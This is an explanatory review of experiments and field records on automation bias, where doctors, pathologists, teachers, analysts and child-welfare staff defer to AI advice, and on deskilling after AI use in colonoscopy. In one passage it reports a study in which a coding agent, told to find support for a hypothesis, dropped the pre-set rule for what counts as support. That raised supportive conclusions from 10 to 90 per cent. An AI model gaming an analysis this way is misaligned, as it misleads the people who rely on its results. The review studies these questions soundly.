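The explanations were images that highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray the model had used. They did little to restore clinicians' accuracy, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, even though they showed that the biased predictions relied on irrelevant features. For example, the model used low bone density in patients over 80, which is no reason to diagnose a lung or heart condition. One possible reason the images helped so little is that they show which area the model used but not which feature in that area. The ribs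 and spine overlap the lungs on a chest X-ray, so a clinician might mistake a highlighted bone for a patch of lung.

### Trained doctors and a chatbot

Neither of these studies trained its participants to question an AI. Qazi and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual sources. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for half the doctors and left them all unaltered for the other half.

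Bihorac describes one of these errors. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The altered recommendation suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis instead, and supported it with an electrical muscle test result that did not appear in the case.

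The main outcome was an overall score for diagnostic reasoning. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), doctors earned points for plausible diagnoses, for the findings that supported or opposed each one, for their final choice and for sensible next steps. Doctors with access to flawed recommendations averaged 73.3 per cent, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1 per cent of cases, compared with 90.5 per cent for the others.

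These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the doctors with flawed advice scored about 23 points lower on the other three cases, where their first choice was right about 62 per cent of the time. The effect was probably larger on doctors who read the wrong advice, because only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

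However, the comparison group received good advice rather than none, so part of the gap may reflect the help that group got rather than harm to the other doctors.

### Pathologists and a working AI's mistakes

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used the real mistakes of a working AI instead of planting errors. The participants were 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. They estimated what percentage of the cells in an image of tissue were tumour cells. Laboratories need to know this before they analyse a tumour's DNA, because a sample with too few tumour cells can give a false negative.

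Each expert assessed 20 images alone and, two weeks later, assessed them again with the AI's estimates. The researchers had trained the AI on images from one collection but tested it on images from three. It was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

The AI improved the experts' estimates on average. Without time pressure, their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. But Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of 25 per cent, the minimum for one type of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 assisted assessments, an expert who had disagreed with the AI about whether the value was above or below this minimum switched to the AI's answer. The switch was right in 29 cases and wrong in 38. The 38 wrong switches were about 7 per cent of all assisted assessments, similar to the 6 to 11 per cent that an earlier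 review found in other areas of medicine.

People often give different answers when they estimate the same image twice, two weeks apart. Nobody in the experiment assessed the images twice without AI, so some of the 38 bad switches may have been ordinary inconsistency. Even a small change in an expert's estimate, such as from 26 to 24 per cent, would count as a switch.

To test the effect of time pressure, the researchers gave the experts a 10-second countdown for half the images. Bad switches were equally common with and without it, at 19 in 280. In those cases, the experts' final estimates were off by 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but with only 19 cases in each condition, this difference could easily be due to chance. There is better evidence that people in a hurry give the AI more weight. On a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it), the experts' average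 reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under the countdown, a statistically significant increase. This extra reliance was not necessarily a mistake, because the AI also made up for much of the accuracy the experts lost by hurrying.

### When patients' outcomes contradict the system

Participants in all these experiments had to find errors in individual pieces of advice. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors would notice that a whole system was wrong if they could see what happened to their patients. They recruited 223 people online who said they worked as doctors, 105 for one experiment and 118 for another. Each participant saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease and could give each one a new drug. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. After each decision, the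 participant immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it, whatever their label. In the second, the drug did nothing, and 70 per cent recovered either way. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues defined the right answer as the difference between the two recovery rates.

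| Experiment | AI's label | Patients given the drug | Doctors' rating of the drug | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| 1 | low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| 2 | high sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| 2 | low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The doctors gave the drug much more often to patients labelled "high sensitivity", and they still thought it worked better for those patients after seeing all 60 outcomes. Neither their attitudes to AI nor their opinion of how reliable this AI was made a significant difference to how often they gave the drug.

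In the first experiment, the doctors' own decisions made the labels look right. At the average treatment rates, about 65 per cent of "high sensitivity" patients would have recovered, compared with 48 per cent of "low sensitivity" patients, only because more of them got the drug. A doctor could discover that the labels were wrong only by comparing treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other. The same problem could arise in a real clinic, where doctors who withhold a treatment from patients with low scores never find out how many it would have helped.

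That explanation does not work for the second experiment, in which both groups recovered equally often whether or not they were treated. The average doctor treated about 35 patients and left about 25 untreated, which was enough to see that the drug wasn't making a large difference. Some doctors may have misunderstood the rating scale. The ratings for "high sensitivity" patients, 69.5 and 67.6, are close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered, so these doctors may have reported that percentage without comparing it with the one for untreated patients. But then they should have given about the same rating for "low sensitivity" patients, who recovered just as often when treated.

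Vinas and colleagues accept that the doctors may have been sensible to defer to the system. The doctors knew nothing about the disease, and medical training teaches them to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. This is a good defence of their first few decisions but a less convincing one of their final ratings, because by then they had seen 60 outcomes and the researchers were asking only what they believed about the drug.

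### An AI that gradually failed

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors would notice an AI system getting worse. Their 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in tests. In the experiment, it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. During the last ten, the screen also showed the picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

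The participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block of ten recordings to 58 per cent in the last. They resisted some of the bad advice, since anyone who always followed the AI would have got all of the last ten wrong. But from the second block onwards they did worse than people without AI. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked about changes in the system, only 18 said they had noticed.

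Half the participants had to record their own classification before they saw the AI's. Schlicker and colleagues expected this to help people catch the AI's errors, but it did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, these participants were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their initial classifications were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so the participants who judged first could still tell normal from abnormal sounds, but they changed many of their correct answers after seeing the AI's.

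These participants also became less confident in their first judgements, although those were no less accurate than before. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the figure of 96 per cent led them to doubt themselves rather than the AI. This would have been reasonable at first, because if someone who is right 80 per cent of the time disagrees with an AI that is right 96 per cent of the time, the odds are six to one that the AI is right.

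However, the number of disagreements was itself evidence about the AI. If the AI were 96 per cent accurate and its errors were independent of the participant's, the two would disagree on about two recordings in ten, and eight or more disagreements would occur in only about one set of ten in 5,000. With an AI that is always wrong, the same participant would disagree on about eight in ten. The participants could therefore have discovered the failure without learning the right answers, but they would have had to count their disagreements and trust their own hearing. Software could keep that count across every doctor in a hospital.

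### Why the rates differ so widely

The best-known results of these experiments range from 7 per cent to 80 per cent, but they measure different things.

| Study | How often the advice was wrong | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 cases | Wrong answers among cases with wrong advice | 55–80% |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 3 of 6 cases | Fall in accuracy compared with no AI | 11.3 points |
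| Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6 cases | Gap in average score over all six cases, compared with right advice | 11.6 points |
| Rosbach and colleagues | substantial errors on about half the images | Right judgements overturned, out of all assisted assessments | 7% |
| Vinas and colleagues | labels always meaningless | Difference in treatment rates between the labels | 34 and 42 points |
| Schlicker and colleagues | all of the last 10 cases | Wrong answers in those 10 cases | 42% |

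The same behaviour can produce very different percentages, depending on how it is counted. Suppose a doctor assesses 100 patients with a system that is wrong about 20 of them. On her own, she would be right about 15 of those 20, but she switches to the system's wrong answer for six of the 15. Rosbach and colleagues would divide those six by all 100 cases, which gives 6 per cent. The reliance ratios divide them by the 15 correct judgements that the system contradicted, which gives 40 per cent. Dratsch and colleagues would count all 11 of her wrong answers among the 20 patients, including five mistakes she would have made without the system, which gives 55 per cent.

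Any figure that averages over all cases depends on how many of them contain errors. If Qazi and colleagues had put errors into one case instead of three, and the doctors had reacted the same way, the gap in average scores would have been about 4 points instead of 12.

Doctors also find some errors much easier to check than others. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eye movements of ten experienced breast-screening readers in the British health service. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the results, published in July 2026. The readers assessed the same mammograms alone and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas. The 60 test cases included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 cases where it had raised a false alarm. For the missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity,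 the share they caught, fell from 71 per cent alone to 39 per cent with the AI. For the false alarms, the share of cases they correctly cleared rose from 21 per cent alone to 39 per cent with the AI.

A reader can check a mark by looking at one spot, but has to search the whole image to find out whether the AI has missed something. The eye-tracking results fit this explanation, since readers' eyes settled on fewer points per second, and for slightly less time, when the AI had missed a cancer. But the AI's false alarms may also have been easy to dismiss because it displayed a suspicion score beside each mark. In one healthy woman's mammogram, the highest score was 35 per cent. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm about her without the AI, and only two did with it, perhaps because the low scores reassured them.

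In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) proposes that AI's usefulness to doctors depends on how much effort it takes to check its output. AI has helped doctors spot abnormalities in images, where they can inspect the marked area quickly. It has been less useful for open-ended diagnosis, where checking a conclusion takes much the same reasoning as reaching it. Sánchez presents this explanation as a hypothesis that nobody has tested directly.

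The system's initial credibility probably also influenced professionals. The radiologists in the 2023 mammography study first saw ten correct suggestions in a row, which made the system look more reliable than it was. It was right 70 per cent of the time afterwards, and a system with that accuracy would have less than a 3 per cent chance of getting ten in a row right. Schlicker's participants were told that their AI was 96 per cent accurate. Neither study compared systems with different initial reputations, so they cannot show how much initial credibility mattered. The effect is also not unique to AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it came from an AI or a human expert.

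### What experience and training changed

Experience helped most clearly in the mammography study. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to be right, and they used correct suggestions equally well. They were therefore better at telling good advice from bad, not just more sceptical.

In the pathology experiment, experts with more experience gave the AI's estimates less weight. Rosbach and colleagues divided them into four groups by years of experience, and reliance fell by about 0.06 on the scale from 0 to 1 with each step up in experience. This measure combines reliance on right and wrong advice, so experienced pathologists may have rejected more of the AI's errors, more of its correct estimates, or both.

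Experience made no detectable difference in the heart-sound experiment, though only 11 of the participants were fully qualified, experienced doctors. In the invented-disease experiment, medical knowledge could not help anyone judge the labels, and the doctors behaved much like members of the public whom Vinas and colleagues had tested earlier on a similar task. Experience therefore seems to protect people when it gives them knowledge they can use to check the advice, but it doesn't make them generally better at noticing that a system is wrong.

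The evidence on training is weaker. Qazi and colleagues showed that wrong advice could still mislead doctors who had taken a 20-hour course. But Sánchez points out that all 44 doctors had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether it helped. Untrained doctors given the same flawed recommendations might have scored much lower, or the same.

### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

The main objection to these experiments is that planted errors are more frequent or less plausible than real ones. Sánchez notes that the advice in the mammography study was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use.

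Real AI errors also mislead professionals, which supports the plausibility of these experiments. The pathologists and the breast-screening readers both saw mistakes that a working AI had made by itself. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, a 2026 study of deposits in the arteries of the neck, doctors used the language model DeepSeek-R1 to help classify written scan reports. Junior doctors went from right to wrong in 33 of 800 readings, or 4.1 per cent. Most of these cases had ambiguous wording or lay close to the boundary between two categories. But the model also cut the junior doctors' most common error from 88 cases to 21.

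If planted errors were less plausible than real ones, doctors should find them easier to reject, and the experiments would underestimate the danger. For example, a doctor could have caught the recommendation that cited a non-existent muscle test by rereading the case, but real errors rarely contain such an obvious clue.

The objection that AI errors are too frequent in these experiments is stronger. Even the studies that used an AI's own mistakes chose cases on which it made many. Taib and colleagues' test set contained an AI error in 28 of its 60 cases. As in the experiments with the general public, a high error rate exaggerates how much harm a system does overall. It does not necessarily exaggerate how people respond to a single error, since frequent errors should, if anything, make people more suspicious.

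For example, suppose an AI for breast screening misses 100 of every 1,000 cancers. If readers catch 39 per cent of those instead of 71 per cent, as in the eye-tracking study, they will miss 32 cancers that they would have found alone. To make up for this, the AI would have to help them find 32 more among the other 900, an improvement of less than 4 percentage points. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, which Sánchez reviews, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women screened. The same system can therefore make readers overlook some cancers and still help them find more in total.

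In the first block of the heart-sound experiment, the AI gave one wrong answer in ten, the closest any of these studies came to a realistic error rate. Participants misclassified an average of 1.9 of those ten recordings. At most one of these mistakes could come from following the AI's error, so on average at least 0.9 came from rejecting correct advice.

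## Experiments on judgement calls with no single right answer

The heart sounds and mammograms in those experiments had a right answer, but many professional decisions do not. An analyst assessing whether a farming programme worked may have to choose between measuring crop yield per hectare and per dollar spent. Both are reasonable, so if she adopts an AI's suggestion, nobody can mark her decision as right or wrong.

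In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a paper that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2026, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin avoided this problem by choosing the AI's preference at random. People who decide independently of the AI will then match its preference about half the time, whatever they prefer. Suppose 80 per cent of analysts would choose yield per hectare on their own. If the AI has no influence, 80 per cent of those given an AI that favours yield per hectare will match it, as will 20 per cent of those given an AI that favours yield per dollar. With half of the analysts in each group, the average is 50 per cent, so a rate well above that is a sign of the AI's influence.

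This method measures influence rather than over-reliance. It can show that an AI changed people's decisions, but not that the decisions got worse.

Researchers can also judge advice against each person's own values. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants considered eight everyday dilemmas with three AI advisers built from their own value profiles. One adviser matched both the decision those values favoured and the reasons for it, one matched only the decision, and one matched only the reasons. This approach suits personal dilemmas better than work for a client, where the analyst's own values should not decide the matter.

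### The farming cooperative trial

Herdagdelen and colleagues recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with whether one thing caused another. Each spent about an hour analysing data with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming and data analysis. Their client was Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an optional advisory service for its members. The board wanted the service to raise productivity by about 3 to 4 per cent. The analysts had to estimate the service's effect and recommend either extending it to every farm or ending it.

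Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the five decisions they faced, each with two defensible options.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| Method of comparison | Compare levels of productivity, adjusting for other differences between farms | Compare how much productivity changed over time (difference-in-differences) |
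| Farms to assess | All members | Only farms enrolled in the service |
| Weighting | By how much each farm produces | Every farm equally |
| Recommendation | End the service | Extend it |

The first four choices can determine the fifth. Suppose the service has two farms. One grows 900 tonnes and gains nothing from the advice, and the other grows 100 tonnes and gains 10 per cent. If both farms count equally, the average gain is 5 per cent, which is above the board's threshold. If they count in proportion to their production, it is 1 per cent, which is well below the threshold. Both figures are correct, but the first measures the gain for the average member and the second measures the gain in the cooperative's total output.

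For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had instructions, hidden from the analysts, to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

### How often the analysts followed the agent

On average across the four analytical decisions, 86 per cent of analysts chose an option when their agent favoured it, compared with 14 per cent when the agent favoured the alternative, a difference of 72 percentage points.

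When the agent disagreed with analysts who had already taken a side, they switched 60 per cent of the time, 53 points more often than when it agreed. This is the clearest evidence that the agent changed people's minds. But it probably rests on only a few dozen decisions, because the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position in 77 per cent of cases, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

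The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy when the agent favoured it, and a difference that large would occur about 7 per cent of the time if the agent had no influence. They also seemed more willing to recommend against their own estimate when the agent favoured doing so, for example by proposing to end a service they had found to be above the threshold. That effect was 23 percentage points, but the evidence for it was weaker still.

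The agent could also affect the recommendation indirectly, through the four earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for those choices correctly predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common recommendation. The 82 per cent is a rough figure, because four coin flips have 16 possible combinations and there were only about three analysts for each. An indirect effect is plausible, though, because the analysts had little left to decide once they had an estimate to compare with the board's threshold.

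### What the analysts said afterwards

The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately. When explaining these decisions, 77 per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. Fifty-two per cent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. None suspected that someone had assigned the agent's preferences, and those who had always followed the agent were as confident as the rest.

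Turner, a blogger on data science, concludes that asking people how much they relied on an AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. The trial supports this, but the figure of 15 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had asked people to justify their choices. An analyst who explains why she used difference-in-differences will normally give the statistical reason, wherever she first heard it, so leaving out the agent doesn't mean she has forgotten its part. The ownership ratings are better evidence, although an analyst who had applied the board's threshold herself had some grounds for calling the recommendation her own.

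Experts can be just as unaware of influences that have nothing to do with AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with altered prices. The agents had an average of seven to nine years' experience, but the listed prices influenced them as much as they influenced undergraduates. The students admitted the influence, while most of the agents denied it and credited their professional judgement.

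### Persuasion and blind reliance

An analyst who accepts a good argument from the agent is not relying on it blindly. The agent in this trial made the best honest case it could for options that were all defensible. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, so they had reason to listen. People who find an argument convincing can also be expected to repeat it. When the agent contradicted a position the analysts had already taken, they kept their position in 40 per cent of cases.

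However, they mostly heard the arguments for one side, and the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might disagree. If the coin had landed the other way, they would have heard the opposite case, and the results suggest that most of them would have accepted it. On 39 per cent of decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. People who hear only one side can weigh it carefully and still reach a conclusion that the other side's arguments would have changed. The analysts' failure, if it was one, was that they did not look for those arguments. This fits the definition of automation bias better than that of blind reliance.

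The agents in this trial gave both a preference and reasons for it, and Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts "were persuaded or went along". Researchers could separate persuasion from deference by having some agents state a preference without giving reasons. If analysts still followed it 86 per cent of the time, the arguments could hardly explain the result.

Simply accepting the agent's suggestion can also be reasonable. If two options are equally good, such as two equally sound statistical methods, an analyst loses nothing by taking the one the agent suggests, and she can spend the time on questions that have a right answer. This argument is less convincing for the weighting of farms, which depends on whether the cooperative cares more about its typical member or its total output. The board should decide that, but an analyst who hasn't noticed the choice can't ask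 them to make it.

### How much weight the trial can bear

The instruction to take a side probably made the agent more one-sided than usual. An agent without that instruction also favours some options, but it may argue for them less persistently or mention the alternative more often. The 86 per cent figure may therefore be too high for everyday work.

The trial also used a single task with invented data. Nearly a third of the 50 participants had no more than two years' professional experience in analysis. Neither experience, education, self-rated expertise nor trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial. But in a group this small, the researchers could have missed a moderate effect from any of these factors.

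Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Researchers register such plans in advance so that they can't choose whichever analysis gives the most striking result. The late registration matters mainly for the effect on the final recommendation, which was already uncertain, because the 72-point effect is too large for the choice of analysis to explain.

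Anthropic also sells the agent it tested. Its main finding is unlikely to help sales, so the conflict of interest is more of a concern for the results that favour the agent.

### Faster work with fewer serious flaws

凤凰网 reports that 55 per cent of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6 per cent of those done with it. With AI, the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65.

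The coin flips determined which options an agent favoured, not who had an agent, so they support the 86 per cent figure but not this comparison. All 50 analysts in the trial had an agent. The people who worked without one may have been less skilled or less motivated, which would make the AI look better than it was.

Even so, the gap is large enough that, if the AI caused only half of it, an organisation that banned the agent to protect its analysts' independence would get about 25 more seriously flawed analyses in every 100. That is a large loss of quality to accept in order to avoid an influence that, on these decisions, moved people from one defensible option to another.

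The influence is also harder to find than the flaws. A reviewer can catch a coding error by checking the code, but KIberblick points out that a review looking only for errors will miss the agent's preference, because the chosen option isn't wrong. To find it, the reviewer would have to ask which other options the analyst considered and whether they would have changed the recommendation.

### Agreement between teams that share a model

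In the trial, the coin flips pushed different analysts in different directions, but an ordinary agent is likely to push everyone the same way. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it any preferences, it chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. Random choice would produce any particular set of five only about 3 per cent of the time.

This makes agreement between analysts less informative. If a decision splits their profession evenly between two options, two analysts working independently will agree half the time. If both use an agent with the same preference, and each follows it 86 per cent of the time, they will agree 76 per cent of the time. The difference grows with the number of analysts and decisions.

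| Agreement | Working independently | Sharing an agent's preference |
|---|---|---|
| Two analysts, one decision | 50% | 76% |
| Three analysts, one decision | 25% | 64% |
| Two analysts, all four analytical decisions | 6% | 33% |

These figures assume that an ordinary agent is as persuasive as the one in the trial, and that following it on one decision doesn't make an analyst more likely to follow it on the next. Independent analysts would also agree more often than this if most of them preferred the same option anyway. But a ministry that commissioned three analyses and received three matching answers could easily mistake one model's preference for three separate judgements. 凤凰网 reports that the researchers warn of this kind of false consensus and think it could even make reviews of AI safety less independent. The problem resembles that of a doctor who shares a program's errors, but it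 can arise even when the model makes no error.

Other evidence suggests that agents don't always settle on a single approach. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each analyse the same data 20 times to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Seventy-three teams of human researchers had already studied this question with the same data. Codex's methods were about as varied as the human teams', and Claude Code tried even more. Claude Code produced an average of 53 estimates per run, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for a sample of the human teams. The agents' estimates were mostly close to the humans'.

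The two findings are compatible. Alizadeh's agents could report any number of analyses, while the Greenfields task required one choice at each step. An agent may try a dozen methods and still prefer the same one every time. Analyses can also vary overall but be nearly uniform on a particular choice. Codex, for example, used ordinary least squares regression, a standard technique, in 95 per cent of its runs.

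Alizadeh and colleagues found that when they told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs that concluded in its favour rose from 10 to 90 per cent, while the estimates stayed essentially the same. To get this result, the agent left out the rule that said how many significant results would count as support. Two teams using the same model could therefore reach opposite conclusions because each had asked for the one it got. Their disagreement would be no better evidence of independent judgement than agreement among teams that had all accepted the model's first suggestion.

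### Identical marks from a teacher or an AI

The cooperative trial did not compare the agent with a human adviser. A confident colleague who argued for only one option might have influenced the analysts just as much. To test whether people defer to AI in particular, a study has to give them identical advice under different source labels, as Logg and colleagues did in their weight-guessing experiment.

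In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) applied the same design to marks for schoolwork. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's work with a deliberately wrong score, and told them that the score came either from an AI or from another teacher. Some teachers saw a score that was too harsh, and others saw one that was too lenient. Each teacher could then revise the score.

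This exercise had a right answer, even though marking involves judgement. According to Silicon Canals, the student in the harsh version got four of the five parts right, so the work should have scored eight, but the score shown was five. The teachers had enough information to spot the mistake.

The researchers measured the gap between the revised marks and a fair mark. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports that when the score was too harsh, this gap was 22 per cent larger if the score had an AI label. When the score was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference.

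The label was the only difference between the two groups, so it must have caused the larger gap for harsh scores. But a general tendency to defer to AI should have made teachers less likely to correct lenient scores as well. Teachers may be reluctant to lower a student's mark whoever gave it, in which case the label would make little difference to lenient scores. They may also attribute a colleague's low mark to strictness but assume that a machine's low mark is impartial. The experiment did not test either explanation.

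Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* quotes Megalokonomou's view that the findings challenge the assumption that human oversight is enough to prevent AI mistakes. They do, but they also raise doubts about how well teachers check each other. The average gap was 22% larger when the harsh score came from an AI than when it came from a colleague, so more than four fifths of the unfairness that teachers left in the AI's marks would have been there even if they had thought a person was responsible.

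## Records and incidents from systems in use

In almost all of the experiments so far, the decisions didn't affect a real patient, client or family. Evidence from systems in use comes from people doing their ordinary jobs. Some of it is in routine records, which cover uneventful decisions as well as bad ones, so researchers can work out how often people departed from a system's advice. The rest comes from incidents serious enough for a court or a parliament to investigate. Investigators can question the people involved and find out why they didn't check, but they can't tell how common such failures are because they only look at cases where something went wrong.

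### Wrong risk scores at a child-welfare hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, software showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records such as the family's criminal justice and welfare history. If the software predicted a high enough risk that a child would end up in care, the screen marked the investigation as mandatory, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close the report without investigating.

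Some of the scores were wrong because a technical fault sometimes made the software read a zero where the county's database held real information. A family with a long history could therefore look as if it had none. Once the county had found the fault, researchers could recalculate each score and compare it with the one staff had seen. The fault had created the conditions of a planted-error experiment, which would have been unethical to run deliberately.

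De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used errors in the displayed scores to test for blind reliance. Their study covers 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017, before and after the county introduced the tool. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher than the displayed one, and around 30 per cent of the others. Staff who followed the score blindly would have investigated the same share of both groups, because the reports looked about equally risky on the screen. When a report should have been marked mandatory, staff were about equally likely to investigate it whatever score they saw, even if that score was more than 12 points too low.

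They investigated about 45 per cent of all reports both before and after the tool arrived, but the tool changed which ones they chose. Among reports whose correct score would have made investigation mandatory, they investigated 58 per cent before the tool and 71 per cent with it.

Staff were worse at catching scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they treated these reports much like reports with correct scores. They investigated 66 per cent of all reports marked mandatory, and 57 per cent of those marked mandatory only because of the fault. They overrode the marking in the other 43 per cent, so they were far from relying on it blindly. Some of the families they investigated may have needed an investigation anyway. Having to ask a supervisor may also have discouraged overrides, whatever staff thought of the score.

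De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the good results mainly to staff having heard the call and being able to look up the same records that the software had misread. Staff had also learned to do the job before the score was introduced. The software's errors were unusually easy to catch because they were errors of fact, and staff had the correct facts. It is less clear that staff would have noticed if the software had given too much weight to a correct fact.

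The recalculated score is also only a prediction, so agreeing with it doesn't prove that a decision was right. The investigations provide some independent evidence. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers went on to offer services in more than half of the cases where that score was too low, and in 15 per cent of the rest. Staff had evidently found families who needed help even though the score on the screen was too low.

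### Detection rates after doctors get used to AI

The hotline staff could correct the software partly because they had years of practice without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether people who started work after the software arrived would do as well. Experienced people might also lose the skill once they rely on a system.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied whether doctors at four Polish centres became less skilled at colonoscopy after working with AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen. From then on they switched it on or off according to the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on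 others. Budzyń and colleagues looked only at examinations done without AI, and compared the share that found at least one adenoma in the three months before the AI was introduced with the share in the three months after.

The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Sánchez searched for direct evidence that AI erodes clinical skills and found only this study. A later Norwegian trial used a similar measure, the share of examinations that find a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

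| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, offers one of several other explanations. He points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase to the suspension of Poland's national screening programme in January 2022, after which the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from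 their waiting lists.

Those patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues still found a clear decline after adjusting for age and sex. They also note that the later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas. But they could not adjust for every difference between the groups, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

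The detection rate with AI, 25.3 per cent, was also below the rate before the AI arrived, although this difference could have been due to chance. This pattern would appear if heavier workloads or different patients had reduced detection in all examinations, or if doctors had become less careful and the AI made up for only part of the loss. In the second case, trials that compare examinations with and without AI in the same months overstate the AI's benefit, because detection in the comparison group has already got worse.

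The decline was also uneven between male and female doctors. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent. At those rates, the five women account for about two thirds of the lost detections. There is no obvious reason why AI should affect women's skill more. It is more likely that some doctors had an unusually good three months beforehand and then returned to their normal level. Budzyń and colleagues suggest the same explanation for the centres with the highest initial rates.

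*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports the Norwegian trial, in which 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, with it, and after the researchers removed it. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. After its removal, neither they nor the experienced doctors differed significantly from where they had started. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were then 0.93 times their original level (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). A small loss of skill is therefore possible, but a loss as large as in the Polish study, where the odds fell to 0.69 times their earlier level, is unlikely.

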